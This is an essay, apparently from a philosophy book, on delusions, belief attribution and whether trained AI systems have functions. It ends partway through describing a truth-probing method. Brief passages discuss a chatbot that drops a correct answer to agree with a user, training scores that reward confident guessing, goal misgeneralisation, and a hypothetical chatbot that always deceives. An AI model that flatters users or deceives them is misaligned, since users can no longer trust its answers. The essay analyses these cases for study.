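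Experiments can test Cohen's distinction between competence and performance if he uses it to predict that people will reason correctly when they have enough time, paper to write on and a reason to care. The results from groups who discussed the Linda problem give that prediction some support. But if he blames performance for every error, even errors that persist under good conditions, the distinction only redescribes the error, and "competence" just means how people ought to reason.

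### A wife who seems to be an impostor

Someone with the *Capgras delusion* believes that an impostor has replaced a person close to him, often his wife or a parent. He may agree that the woman in front of him looks exactly like his wife but insist that she is someone else. Psychiatrists call a false belief a delusion if the person holds it with strong conviction despite the evidence and other people's efforts to change his mind.

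Many psychologists explain such delusions by two separate faults, one that suggests the strange idea and another that stops the person from rejecting it. In the Capgras delusion, the strange idea seems to come from a missing emotional response. In 1997 Hadyn Ellis and colleagues measured tiny changes in sweating while people looked at photographs of faces. Most people respond more strongly to familiar faces than to strangers', but the people with the Capgras delusion didn't. A man with this delusion may recognise his wife's face without the feeling that normally comes with it.

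Something besides the missing response to familiar faces must be wrong with people who think that impostors have replaced someone they know. In 1995 Daniel Tranel and colleagues described patients with damage to the front of the brain who also lacked that response but didn't think that impostors had replaced anyone.

The same reasoning applies to a rarer delusion, in which people think their own reflection is a stranger. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, describe two patients whom Nora Breen and colleagues studied. One, F.E., had great difficulty processing faces. The other, T.H., processed faces normally but no longer understood how mirrors work. Either problem could make a reflection seem like someone else, but other people have the same problems without the delusion. Both patients also had progressive dementia, which may have damaged their ability to reject an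 absurd idea.

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, can describe this second fault. To find the new odds of a hypothesis, we multiply the old odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Suppose a man puts the odds against an impostor at a million to one, and he would be a thousand times more likely to lack the feeling with an impostor than with his wife. The odds against an impostor should still be a thousand to one. If he concludes that she is an impostor, he has given the new evidence far too much weight or forgotten how unlikely impostors are.

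McKay and Dennett mention a suggestion that other delusions come from the opposite bias. A person who can't move her arm after a stroke, but insists that she can, may be holding on to an old belief and giving the new evidence too little weight.

The evidence for a missing emotional response is more direct than the evidence for the second fault. Psychologists can test for the emotional response by measuring sweating, but they infer much about the second fault from the fact that some people have the strange experience without becoming deluded. To make the explanation more convincing, they would need a separate test of how people revise their beliefs, one that deluded patients fail and people who have only the strange experience pass.

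### Whether a delusion is a belief

Some philosophers and psychiatrists doubt that the man believes what he says. McKay and Dennett report that people with the Capgras delusion rarely tell the police that a relative is missing, and that people who claim to be Napoleon are seldom seen giving orders to troops. The psychiatrist Germán Berrios thought such statements were empty speech acts that express no belief. The philosopher Gregory Currie suggested that the person mistakes imagining something for believing it. On his account, a woman who says she is dead only imagines that she is, but believes that she believes it.

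In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti defends the ordinary description of delusions as beliefs. Her opponents argue that delusions can't be beliefs because they don't fit with the person's other beliefs, don't respond to evidence and often don't lead to action. Bortolotti replies that many ordinary beliefs fail in the same ways. People hold on to prejudices and superstitions in spite of the evidence and often don't act on their principles, but we still count these as beliefs. She thinks delusions are more irrational than these beliefs but not a different kind of state. If she is right, Dennett and Davidson were wrong to make rationality a condition of having beliefs.

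This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that a single serious breach of rationality rules out a belief. It is weaker against Cherniak, who requires a believer to make only some of the obvious inferences. A man who says that his wife has vanished but never wonders where she is has missed a very obvious one. Another patient might lock the "impostor" out and search for his wife, and some deluded people do act on what they say, occasionally with violence. We could reasonably say that the man who searches believes what he says, and be less sure about the man who doesn't search.

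Even then, the man may have other reasons for not searching for his wife. He may be frightened or depressed, or he may have learned that nobody takes him seriously. Bortolotti's critics would have to rule these out before using his inaction as evidence that he doesn't believe she has gone.

### Broken systems and useful illusions

McKay and Dennett divide false beliefs into those caused by a breakdown in the system that forms beliefs and those the system produces when working normally. They explain the difference with two watches. An expensive watch that loses ten seconds a day is faulty if the manufacturer promised better, but a cheap one that loses a minute a day may be working as well as anyone intended.

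Evolved systems have no written design specification, so McKay and Dennett identify malfunctions using Millikan's historical standard, which judges a system by what it was selected to do. By this standard, delusions such as F.E.'s are malfunctions, like the errors of a damaged retina. Believing a skilful liar is more like seeing a white wall as red under a red light, because the system is working normally in misleading conditions.

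Dennett had tied belief to rationality for decades, but here he uses a functional theorist's standard. He and McKay admit that it doesn't always give a clear answer. They don't know how tired someone has to be before her mistakes count as a breakdown, or how to classify the mistakes of someone drunk, since alcohol may have played no part in the evolution of belief.

They also discuss false beliefs that might come from a part *designed* to break. A boat's propeller may have a pin that snaps if the propeller hits a log, which saves the engine. Perhaps extreme stress can similarly disable whatever normally stops people from believing what they want to be true. A musician known as B.X. lost the use of his arms and legs in a car accident, and his partner soon left him. He came to believe that she was still faithful to him, and his doctor thought this belief protected him from despair. But B.X.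 had also suffered severe head injuries, so the normal check on his beliefs may have failed because of damage rather than by design.

McKay and Dennett's main question is whether evolution has ever favoured false beliefs because the beliefs themselves were useful. They reject most of the candidates. A person who looks both ways on an empty road, or an animal that avoids harmless berries, may believe only that there might be danger, which need not be false. A sugar pill may help a patient who thinks it is medicine, but they think this is a side effect of a tendency to respond to real signs of help.

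They accept only *positive illusions*, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about ourselves, our families and our prospects. In one study, 95 per cent of people rated their partner above the average partner for qualities such as intelligence and warmth. In another, 86 per cent of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. Such beliefs could help keep couples together and make parents more devoted.

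A study of gay men with AIDS in the late 1980s, when the disease was usually fatal, found that men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than men who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and time since diagnosis. However, the study couldn't show that the illusion kept anyone alive, since the men may have differed in other ways that affected both their attitude and their health. The questionnaire also included the statement "I refuse to believe that this problem has happened", which a man could agree with out of defiance while knowing exactly what was wrong with him.

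The commentators disagreed about how common useful false beliefs are. Millikan (2010) questioned whether even positive illusions meet McKay and Dennett's criteria. Wilson and Lynn (2010) thought evolution had favoured many false beliefs, but that positive illusions were a weak example. In *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs* (2009), Dan Sperber pointed out that people get most of their false beliefs from one another. He thought these usually result from the limits of the mechanisms involved, not from malfunctions, and that few if any are adaptations. In their reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) said that some critics were too reluctant to accept that useful false beliefs exist, and others too ready to see them everywhere.

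Even if McKay and Dennett are right about positive illusions, these beliefs would be just as useful if they were true, as would the mothers' beliefs about the pain of childbirth. So natural selection may have favoured a tendency to believe such things without evidence, rather than to believe falsehoods as such.

### One card and one impostor

Suppose that a student says she needs to see cards (a) and (c), and a man says that his wife is an impostor.

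A normative theorist can say that the student has mostly sensible beliefs about the cards but is mistaken about what would test the rule. The man's missing feeling explains why the idea of an impostor occurred to him, which is the kind of history Dennett requires for a false belief. But it doesn't explain why he accepts the idea, since other people with the same missing feeling don't. To predict what he will say tomorrow, we need to know about his illness as well as what it would be rational for him to believe. Dennett can allow this, but he judges an attribution by whether it helps us predict behaviour. If attributing irrational beliefs to people regularly predicts their behaviour better than any attribution that makes them rational, even after psychologists have ruled out misunderstandings, he should accept that they have those beliefs. The more often this happens, the less reason there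 is to define belief by rationality.

On Stich's view, the student's mistake is easy to describe because most of us would make it too. This implies that people who find the task easy, and can't imagine getting it wrong, should find it harder to say what she believes. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would count against Stich if these people could describe her belief just as easily as everyone else. The man's delusion is a more immediate problem for Stich, who said that explanations by belief and desire don't apply to exotic and insane people. Doctors and relatives find it natural to say that the man thinks his wife is an impostor. Stich could answer that the man's state is similar enough to one we can imagine, especially if he locks her out and searches for the real one. He would then need to explain why we overlook such a large difference in how the man came to be in that state.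 It would support Stich's view if people became less willing to attribute the belief as the man drew fewer of the usual conclusions from it.

A functional theorist can accept that the student's beliefs about the cards have their ordinary contents, and probably nothing in her has malfunctioned. Stich suggests that many mistakes come from using a way of thinking outside the conditions in which it evolved, and our ancestors didn't have to reason about masked cards. The man does seem to have a malfunction, but his words can still mean what they usually mean because the system that produced his belief has a history of getting things right.

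If his delusion turned out to be a protective response, as B.X.'s may have been, the diagnosis would change but the content of his belief would not. A more damaging discovery would be a belief whose content we could all recognise, but which came from a mechanism that had only ever served to comfort people. Kingsbury answered such cases by arguing that a comforting belief gets its content from the wider system it belongs to. That answer would fail if the mechanism turned out to be separate from the rest of the system.

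## The functions of trained AI systems, and when their errors are malfunctions

Natural selection and learning gave the deluded man's systems functions, so a functional theorist can ask which system has failed. A language model has no ancestors that survived by getting things right, but it might get functions from its designers' purposes, the training that shaped its internal processes, or its users' purposes.

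Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a minor railway bridge opened. The chatbot replies, with no sign of doubt, that it opened on 14 May 1871, but it opened in 1874. Developers call confident false answers like this *hallucinations*, a word that suggests something has gone wrong with the mechanism. Whether something has may depend on whether we judge the chatbot by its designer's aims, its training or its user's needs. The company that designed the chatbot wanted it to answer factual questions correctly, and it didn't. But training may have favoured this kind of answer. The user may be a local historian, who needs the true date, or a novelist, who only wants one that sounds right.

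### How training changes a network

Nobody writes down what a language model should say about bridges. The model is a network, in effect a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. A method called *gradient descent* sets the weights. In the first phase of training it works roughly like this:

1. A program takes a passage of ordinary text and gives the network everything up to a certain word.
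2. The network assigns a probability to each word that might come next.
3. The program looks at the word that did come next and calculates a *loss*, which is high if the network gave that word a low probability. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability. The loss is about 2.3 if the network gave the right word a 10 per cent chance, and about 0.7 if it gave it 50 per cent.
4. For every weight, the program calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly.
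5. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a weight is 0.50, the loss rises by 2 for each unit of increase in the weight, and the step size is 0.01. The new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48.
6. The program repeats all this with other passages, an enormous number of times.

Developers then *fine-tune* the network, training it further on a narrower task, such as giving helpful and accurate answers. They often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the network receives a score for what it did instead of a correct answer to copy.

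### Whether training is a kind of selection

On the functional view, functions come from past selection, which may be natural selection or "some other similar process", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whether training gives AI systems functions in this sense depends on whether gradient descent is similar enough to natural selection.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training can give parts of a network functions, much as natural selection gives functions to parts of animals. Natural selection changes a population and training changes a single network, but in both cases an environment supplies inputs, the population or network responds, and the results determine which of its features last. His main example is AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, a certain pattern of activity came to occur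 when AlexNet received a picture of a panda. Training tended to preserve the weights that led from this pattern to the label "panda", because the label was then usually right. It is natural to say that the pattern is for registering pandas, just as part of a frog's brain is for registering food.

Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect. For one thing, no rival networks die out in gradient descent. This difference may not matter much, and it even avoids an objection that the philosopher Elliott Sober made to explanations by natural selection. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006) describes the objection. An animal has a useful trait because its mother gained the trait by mutation and passed it on. The animal's uncle lacked the trait and died, but his death doesn't explain why the animal has it. Sober concluded that selection only eliminates. Karen Neander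 replied that selection can help to explain an individual's traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Gradient descent is clearly cumulative, since each step starts from the weights left by the last, and it also changes the network whose features we want to explain.

A more serious difference is that mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, while in gradient descent the program calculates which change would help and then makes it. The weight in step 5 fell to 0.48 because of what a lower weight *would* do, whereas the usual account bases functions on what earlier items actually did.

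A defender can reply that what matters is why the weight stays where it is. If 0.48 leads to bad predictions on later passages, the program will change it again. Weights that survive to the end of training do so partly because, together with other weights, they have lowered the loss on many passages. This is a good reply, but it doesn't apply to every weight. Some may survive because they make no difference to the loss, so the program doesn't change them. Such weights are like the thumping of the heart, which has no function, so we can't assume that a part of a network has a function just because it is still there after training.

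Something can last because of its effects without having a function. In an example from Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who counts natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate sources of function instead of offering a single definition that excludes the leak. Both can build complicated systems that bring about the same outcome in many circumstances. Butlin adds that learning itself has a function, because evolution or an engineer produced it. For AI, the designers' purposes are therefore part of the reason for treating training as a source of functions.

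In 1993, Dretske thought that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial thing gets its abilities from its makers. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed networks that learn. Most functional theorists accept that a dog's learning gives its states functions. They would need a good reason to deny that training does the same for a network's states. The lack of rivals or random mutations in training isn't a good reason, because a dog can learn without either.

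### Bridges, texts and people's opinions

Even if training selects a network's states, we still need to know what it selects them *for*. Suppose a guidebook misprinted the year a bridge opened as 1871, and dozens of websites copied the error. In the first phase of training, a state that leads the network to expect "1871" after "the bridge opened in" lowers the loss because the training texts contain that year, regardless of when the bridge actually opened.

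*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* reaches the uncomfortable conclusion that a model that predicts the next words well isn't misrepresenting anything by its own standard. If the model gives the wrong opening date for a bridge, an onlooker can object that the bridge opened in 1874, but a theory that explains content without relying on interpreters can't use the onlooker's standard.

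Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière try to answer this in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026). The problem is whether the lists of numbers inside a language model, its vectors, can be about bridges and dogs or only about patterns in language. They think a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection that gave it the function of doing so.

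Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. People write about the world after looking at it, so their texts carry information about it. In an earlier version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) compared this to how most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near any, because we have heard about it from people who learned about it from others.

The 2023 version also described evidence that language models arrange colour words in much the same way that standard colour systems arrange colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière denied that this match was enough to make the models' states about colours, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between any two sets of things. The second condition is needed because a network's states for different years might likewise fall in the right order without being about years.

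Fine-tuning provides the best case for meeting the second condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in a post for the Brains Blog that when developers fine-tune a model to be accurate, its success depends on facts about the world. Training keeps states that lead to true answers because of the information those states carry. They are more tentative about models trained only to predict text. Their most plausible example is a network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game and, in doing so, develops states that track the pieces.

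So the state that produces "1871" might mean something like "texts say 1871" after the first phase of training and "the bridge opened in 1871" after fine-tuning. Similarly, Nanay points out that an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg have a common origin, though natural selection favoured them for different things.

One difficulty is that the developers probably never fine-tuned the model on this particular bridge. Millikan's account of honey bees suggests an answer, since the bees' rule for dancing also covers new distances. If fine-tuning favoured a general way of answering questions from stored dates, that general way could give content to a stored date that never came up in fine-tuning.

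*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, gives a different account of fine-tuning. On this account, the states of a model trained only to predict text represent which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. The people who rate the model's answers can reward only what they believe is true. If they look up the bridge's date in the misprinted guidebook, they will reward "1871". The model's state would then accurately represent what people believe about the bridge, so the false date would involve no misrepresentation inside the model.

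This argument seems to prove too much. A schoolgirl gets a tick for writing "1871" if her teacher has read the same guidebook, but it doesn't follow that her belief is about her teacher's opinions. A critic could answer that the girl also uses her beliefs for other things, such as working out whether her great-grandfather could have crossed the bridge, whereas a model may do nothing with the date except produce text for people to approve. That is a fair point about some models, but not about cases where success is independent of anyone's opinion. For example, developers can reward a model for writing a program that runs, and Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer robot systems whose training rewards actions for their physical results.

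Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that what matters here is the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for, but thinks the problem is still unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that, because a model's history is so unlike ours, its states may have contents that don't match any human concept. In that case, neither "the bridge opened in 1871" nor "texts say 1871" would quite describe the state's content.

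### What its makers and users want from it

The false date looks much more like a failure if the model's functions come from the people who made it. Nanay thinks artefacts get their functions this way. If someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain its function, even if it never opens one. Similarly, a programmer's design is enough to explain what a program is for. Nanay doesn't think natural selection explains the functions of our minds in the same way, so he rejects Dennett's claim that our thoughts get their meaning just as a robot's states do. He adds that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

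A programmer's design explains less about a system that learns. Nanay himself mentions AI systems that had acquired impressive abilities without built-in routines. Nobody decided what each part of a language model is for, and Hurshman argued in 2024 that these parts have no functions that come from anyone's intentions, because the engineers don't know enough about the parts to intend functions for them.

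*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted the concrete to last. Forming plates is the minerals' function because that is how they make it last. Similarly, if people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its *deployment function*. If one of its components helps it do so by carrying information about dates, carrying that information is the component's function, whatever the training rewarded.

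One argument for this account is that it suits researchers who study the insides of networks. They usually want to know why a model fails at the job people now give it, and the model's history may not help explain that. The account also avoids the Swampman problem, because if a random number generator happened to produce a perfect copy of a chatbot's weights, the copy's components would have functions as soon as someone put it to use.

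But the account defines a deployment function as whatever people design, deploy *or* use a system to do, and these can conflict. If the historian and the novelist ask the same chatbot the same question at the same moment, the component that supplies the date fails the historian but serves the novelist perfectly well. What its states mean would then depend on who was using it, as with the coin-testing machine in Panama. That is a poor basis for saying what a chatbot believes, even if most people can accept it for a machine that sells drinks.

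The account also makes it hard to separate misrepresentation from malfunction. On this account, a component misrepresents when it fails to carry the information it is supposed to carry, and malfunctions when it fails to make its usual contribution, so every misrepresentation is a malfunction. But healthy eyes see a white wall as red under a red light, and a component that stores dates may be working properly when all the texts have the wrong date. A defender could fix this by saying that a component malfunctions only if it couldn't do its job even in suitable conditions. For the component that stores dates, suitable conditions would include accurate texts.

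### When it pays to guess

Now suppose there was no misprint and the training texts never gave the bridge's date. Based on similar bridges, the network assigns 1871 a probability of 20 per cent, more than any other year. Should it answer "1871" or "I don't know"?

Whether it is better to guess or to admit ignorance depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. Admitting ignorance earns 0, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so admitting ignorance is better.

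More generally, suppose that the answer has a probability *p* of being right, and that a wrong answer loses *c* points. A guess then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average, which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess with a 20 per cent chance | When guessing beats "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Whenever there is any chance of being right |
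| 1 | −0.6 | When the chance is above 50 per cent |
| 3 | −2.2 | When the chance is above 75 per cent |

Students who take a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for mistakes soon learn not to leave blanks. Fine-tuning can have the same effect on a model if developers score its answers this way. A test scored this way after training doesn't change any weights, but it can still favour guessing. For example, a company might train ten versions of a chatbot, release the one with the best score and discard the rest. This is ordinary selection among competing versions, whether or not gradient descent also counts as selection.

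If guessing became common because it earned points, then the mechanism that produced "1871" is doing what training favoured it for. The answer is still false if it is about the bridge. Similarly, the caution of Stich's berry-avoiding animal works as it should but still gives the animal false beliefs.

It also matters which state is false. The network may have an internal state that gives 1871 a 20 per cent chance, and this may be a reasonable estimate, but the sentence that reaches the user expresses no doubt. In that case, only the sentence misrepresents how likely 1871 is.

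### Three histories of the same mistake

The user sees the same words however the date went wrong, but only some histories involve a malfunction:

| How the chatbot came to answer "1871" | Is there a malfunction? | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| A guidebook misprinted the date and other texts copied it. | No. The network learned what the texts said. | Better texts |
| No text gave the date, and the scoring rewarded guesses. | Not by the standard of training. By the company's standard, it depends on what counts as a malfunction. | A different way of scoring answers |
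| The network used to answer "1874", but a faulty memory chip changed some of its weights. | Yes, whether its function comes from training or from the company. | An undamaged copy of the weights |

In the first case the chatbot is like someone who believes a skilful liar, and in the third it is like the driver whose injury made her misread the fuel gauge.

The second case is harder. If the company wanted a chatbot that answers only when it has good evidence, it never got one. People usually call such a chatbot badly designed rather than broken, and would say the same of the chess program that loses its queen by looking too few moves ahead. If the company knew that its chatbot would sometimes guess, and sold it with a warning, the chatbot resembles McKay and Dennett's cheap watch, which works as well as anyone intended.

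The novelist has no complaint in any of the three cases, even the one with the faulty chip, so a user's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether anything has broken.

The table also suggests that "hallucination" is a misleading name for all these errors. Someone who hallucinates because of a fever is malfunctioning, but a chatbot that guesses because it was rewarded for guessing is not, though it may need new training.

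### Running past the coin

A chatbot that guesses well is good at something its designers didn't want it to do. When a system acts over many steps, an unintended skill like this can make the system seem to have a goal of its own.

Butlin distinguishes functions, which parts of a system can have, from goals, which belong to whole systems. A heart has a function but no goal. He says that sorting pictures is likewise a function of AlexNet and not a goal, because the label it gives one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Reinforcement learning is different because a system can learn to do something now for what it makes possible later.

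Suppose that a character in a computer game has to jump a ditch and then grab a coin worth ten points. A method called *Q-learning* keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the points that will eventually follow if the character takes action *a* in situation *s*. Every estimate starts at 0. After each action, the program moves the estimate in the direction of an error, which it calculates as follows:

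*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the number of points the action earned immediately, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. *γ* makes later points count for slightly less, and we can set it to 0.9. The first time the character grabs the coin, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. If the program adjusts the estimate by half of the error, the estimate for grabbing the coin becomes 5.

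The next time the character jumps the ditch, it earns nothing immediately, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for jumping becomes 2.25. The character will come to jump because of where jumping leads. According to Butlin, this makes the system an agent with a goal. A second network might learn from labelled examples to make all the same moves. Butlin denies that this network would be an agent, since it didn't come to make the moves because of where they lead.

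By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict text isn't an agent either, because its predictions during training never affected which word it saw next. But developers now fine-tune most chatbots. When they use reinforcement learning, each word a chatbot produces becomes part of the input for the next, and the score depends on the whole reply. That seems to meet Butlin's condition. Someone could object that a reply is a single action, like choosing one of several slot machines, and Butlin doesn't think that learning which machine pays best makes a system an agent. The objection is weaker for systems that spend hours using tools, because each action changes what they have to deal with next.

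Now suppose the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and someone then moves it to the middle. The character jumps every ditch, runs past the coin and stops at the right-hand end. AI researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from falling into a ditch because the character's skills are intact, and more practice at jumping would only make it better at reaching the wrong place.

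In training, going to the right-hand end and going to the coin earned exactly the same points, so Butlin's account doesn't determine which was the character's goal. This is Fodor's problem about flies and small dark moving things. Neander's answer may help, since selection can't favour a sensitivity that a creature never had. If nothing in the network ever responded to the coin, training can't have favoured the network for finding coins. But if the network responded to both the coin and the right-hand wall, its training history may leave the character's goal indeterminate.

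The designers can still say the character has failed, because they wanted it to get the coin, but by the standard of training it may have succeeded. The difference can be explained without a malfunction.

The false date could be a case of this kind. If the people who rated the chatbot's answers liked confident ones, it may have learned to produce whatever answer would please them. To test this, a user could ask about a bridge whose opening date the chatbot reliably gets right, and mention that he thinks it opened ten years later than it did. If the chatbot drops the right answer to agree with him, the error is probably not due to a lack of information.

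### The same wrong date, or a different one each time

A character that always runs to the right makes the same mistake each time, but other errors vary. Statisticians distinguish *bias*, the difference between the average answer and the truth, from *variance*, the spread of the answers around their average. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

Suppose we ask three chatbots the year of the bridge's opening, many times each. The right answer is 1874.

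- The first always answers 1871. It has a bias of three years and no variance, so its average squared error is 9 + 0 = 9.
- The second answers 1871 half the time and 1877 the other half. Its average answer is exactly right, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9. Its average squared error is also 9.
- The third answers 1871 half the time and 1875 the other half. Its average answer is 1873, so its average squared error is 1 + 4 = 5.

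A single wrong answer of "1871" could come from any of the three.

A chatbot that keeps changing its answer may be working properly. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, according to the probabilities that the network gives. If the network gives five different years a 20 per cent chance each, the chatbot's answer will vary from one occasion to the next, even if those probabilities are the best anyone could get from its training texts. Designers include this randomness because it makes the writing less repetitive. Randomness can also have a biological function. For example, a hare that zigzags unpredictably is harder to catch.

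An AI system can fail at long tasks in many different ways without malfunctioning. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Its failures will be scattered, because the mistake can come at any step. This is a serious limitation, but it isn't a malfunction if training never made the system more reliable than that.

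A broken mechanism can also be consistent. The jammed float in the driver's tank always gives the same reading. To show that a chatbot is malfunctioning, an engineer would do better to compare it with an undamaged copy. If two copies of the same network receive the same words and give very different probabilities, one of the machines running them is probably faulty. The engineer can discover this without working out what the chatbot is for, but she would need to know its function to say which differences matter.

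Consistent errors are better evidence of an unintended goal than scattered ones, because we can use the goal to predict what the system will do next. They aren't conclusive, since a guidebook with a misprint also gives the same wrong answer every time, and it has no goal. Similarly, if a chatbot gives a different year each time we ask the same question, we have little reason to say that it believes any of its answers. A chatbot that always answers 1871 is a better candidate for having a belief, but Mrs T also consistently said that McKinley was assassinated, even though she couldn't say whether he was dead.

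## How researchers test language models for beliefs

Researchers have questioned language models, examined their internal activity and trained them on falsehoods to find out whether the models believe what they say. The tests rely on assumptions from different views of what a belief is.

### McCarthy's thermostats

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) made an early case for attributing beliefs to machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes something if this gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Someone with a complete listing of a program could in principle predict its behavior by simulating it, but the simulation might be a billion times too slow. McCarthy also noticed that people often correct a program by first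 identifying its false belief and then looking for the mechanism that produced it.

McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat, which he said can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and has the goal that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these attributions to understand a thermostat, but he found them helpful when the heating in his own house made the upstairs too hot one day. It seemed that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact, neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck.

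In his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy complained that Dennett required "unnecessarily complete intentional structures" before he would attribute any beliefs. He compared this to starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful, and he thought a thermostat was like the number 1. He suspected that a system could even have beliefs without having goals, which would make it easier to attribute beliefs to a language model that doesn't seem to have any goals. He also thought that some malfunctions don't force us to take the physical stance. If we notice that an alarm clock runs slow, we can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors.

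McCarthy's criteria apply to the whole set of beliefs we attribute to a machine. The set should be as consistent as possible, include the obvious consequences of the beliefs in it, and change sensibly when new information arrives. If we also attribute goals, the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve them. Other things being equal, we should prefer the set with fewer beliefs. These criteria are close to Dennett's rules, though less demanding. McCarthy doubted that two very different sets would ever meet them equally well, because we would then be unable to decide between rival accounts of what our acquaintances believe.

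### The woman who always takes tea

McCarthy's confidence depends heavily on the assumption that the machine acts to achieve its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without this assumption. It describes an agent by a *reward function* R, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. A pair (p, R) fits an agent if p(R) is the agent's actual behaviour.

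Suppose a woman always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three pairs fit her:

| What the drinks are worth to her | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tea 1, coffee 0 | She takes the drink worth most. | Tea |
| Tea −1, coffee 0 | She takes the drink worth least. | Tea |
| Both 0 | She takes tea whatever it is worth. | Tea |

In the second row she dislikes tea and chooses as badly as she can. We can construct an opposite like this for any pair of a planner p and a reward function R. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one. Then −p, given −R, does what p does given R, because the two minus signs cancel. Watching the woman for longer won't show which account is right, since both predict the same choices in every situation.

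Choosing the simplest account doesn't settle whether the woman likes tea or dislikes it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and in any reasonable programming language, two minus signs add very little to that length. A preference for simplicity may even favour absurd accounts. If we apply the first row's method to everything a real person does, we get an account of someone who wants to do exactly what she does and so never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this account is about as simple as any that fits. They conjecture, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a person, with all her biases, is more complex.

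The theorem is about desires, but a similar argument works for beliefs. A chatbot that answers yes-no questions might believe its answers and try to be truthful, or it might believe the opposite of every answer and always try to deceive. Its answers would be the same either way.

To choose between such accounts, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which we can't get from observing behaviour. On the normative view, we assume that the agent is fairly rational, and on the similarity view, that she is fairly like us. Because people often agree about who is being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions of this kind.

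A functional theorist can look inside the agent, but that isn't enough either. If we found a number in the woman's head that was high for tea and low for coffee, it might measure how good each drink is or how bad. On Papineau's account, the state is a desire for tea if learning strengthened it because it led her to tea.

### Looking for truth without labels

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives another reason for looking inside a language model. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks is true. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can record every number in the network, change any of them and restart the model with its memory erased, which they can't do with a person.

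Researchers usually use a *probe*, a small separate program that receives some of the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing a sentence. The probe doesn't receive the sentence itself. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true.

Researchers can train a probe on sentences they have labelled true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in 2023, and their probe was impressively accurate. But their sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which showed that the probe had not learned to detect truth in general. Labels also record what researchers know rather than what the model believes.

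Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, works as follows:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻).
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
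3. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting which word came last.
4. Adjust the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

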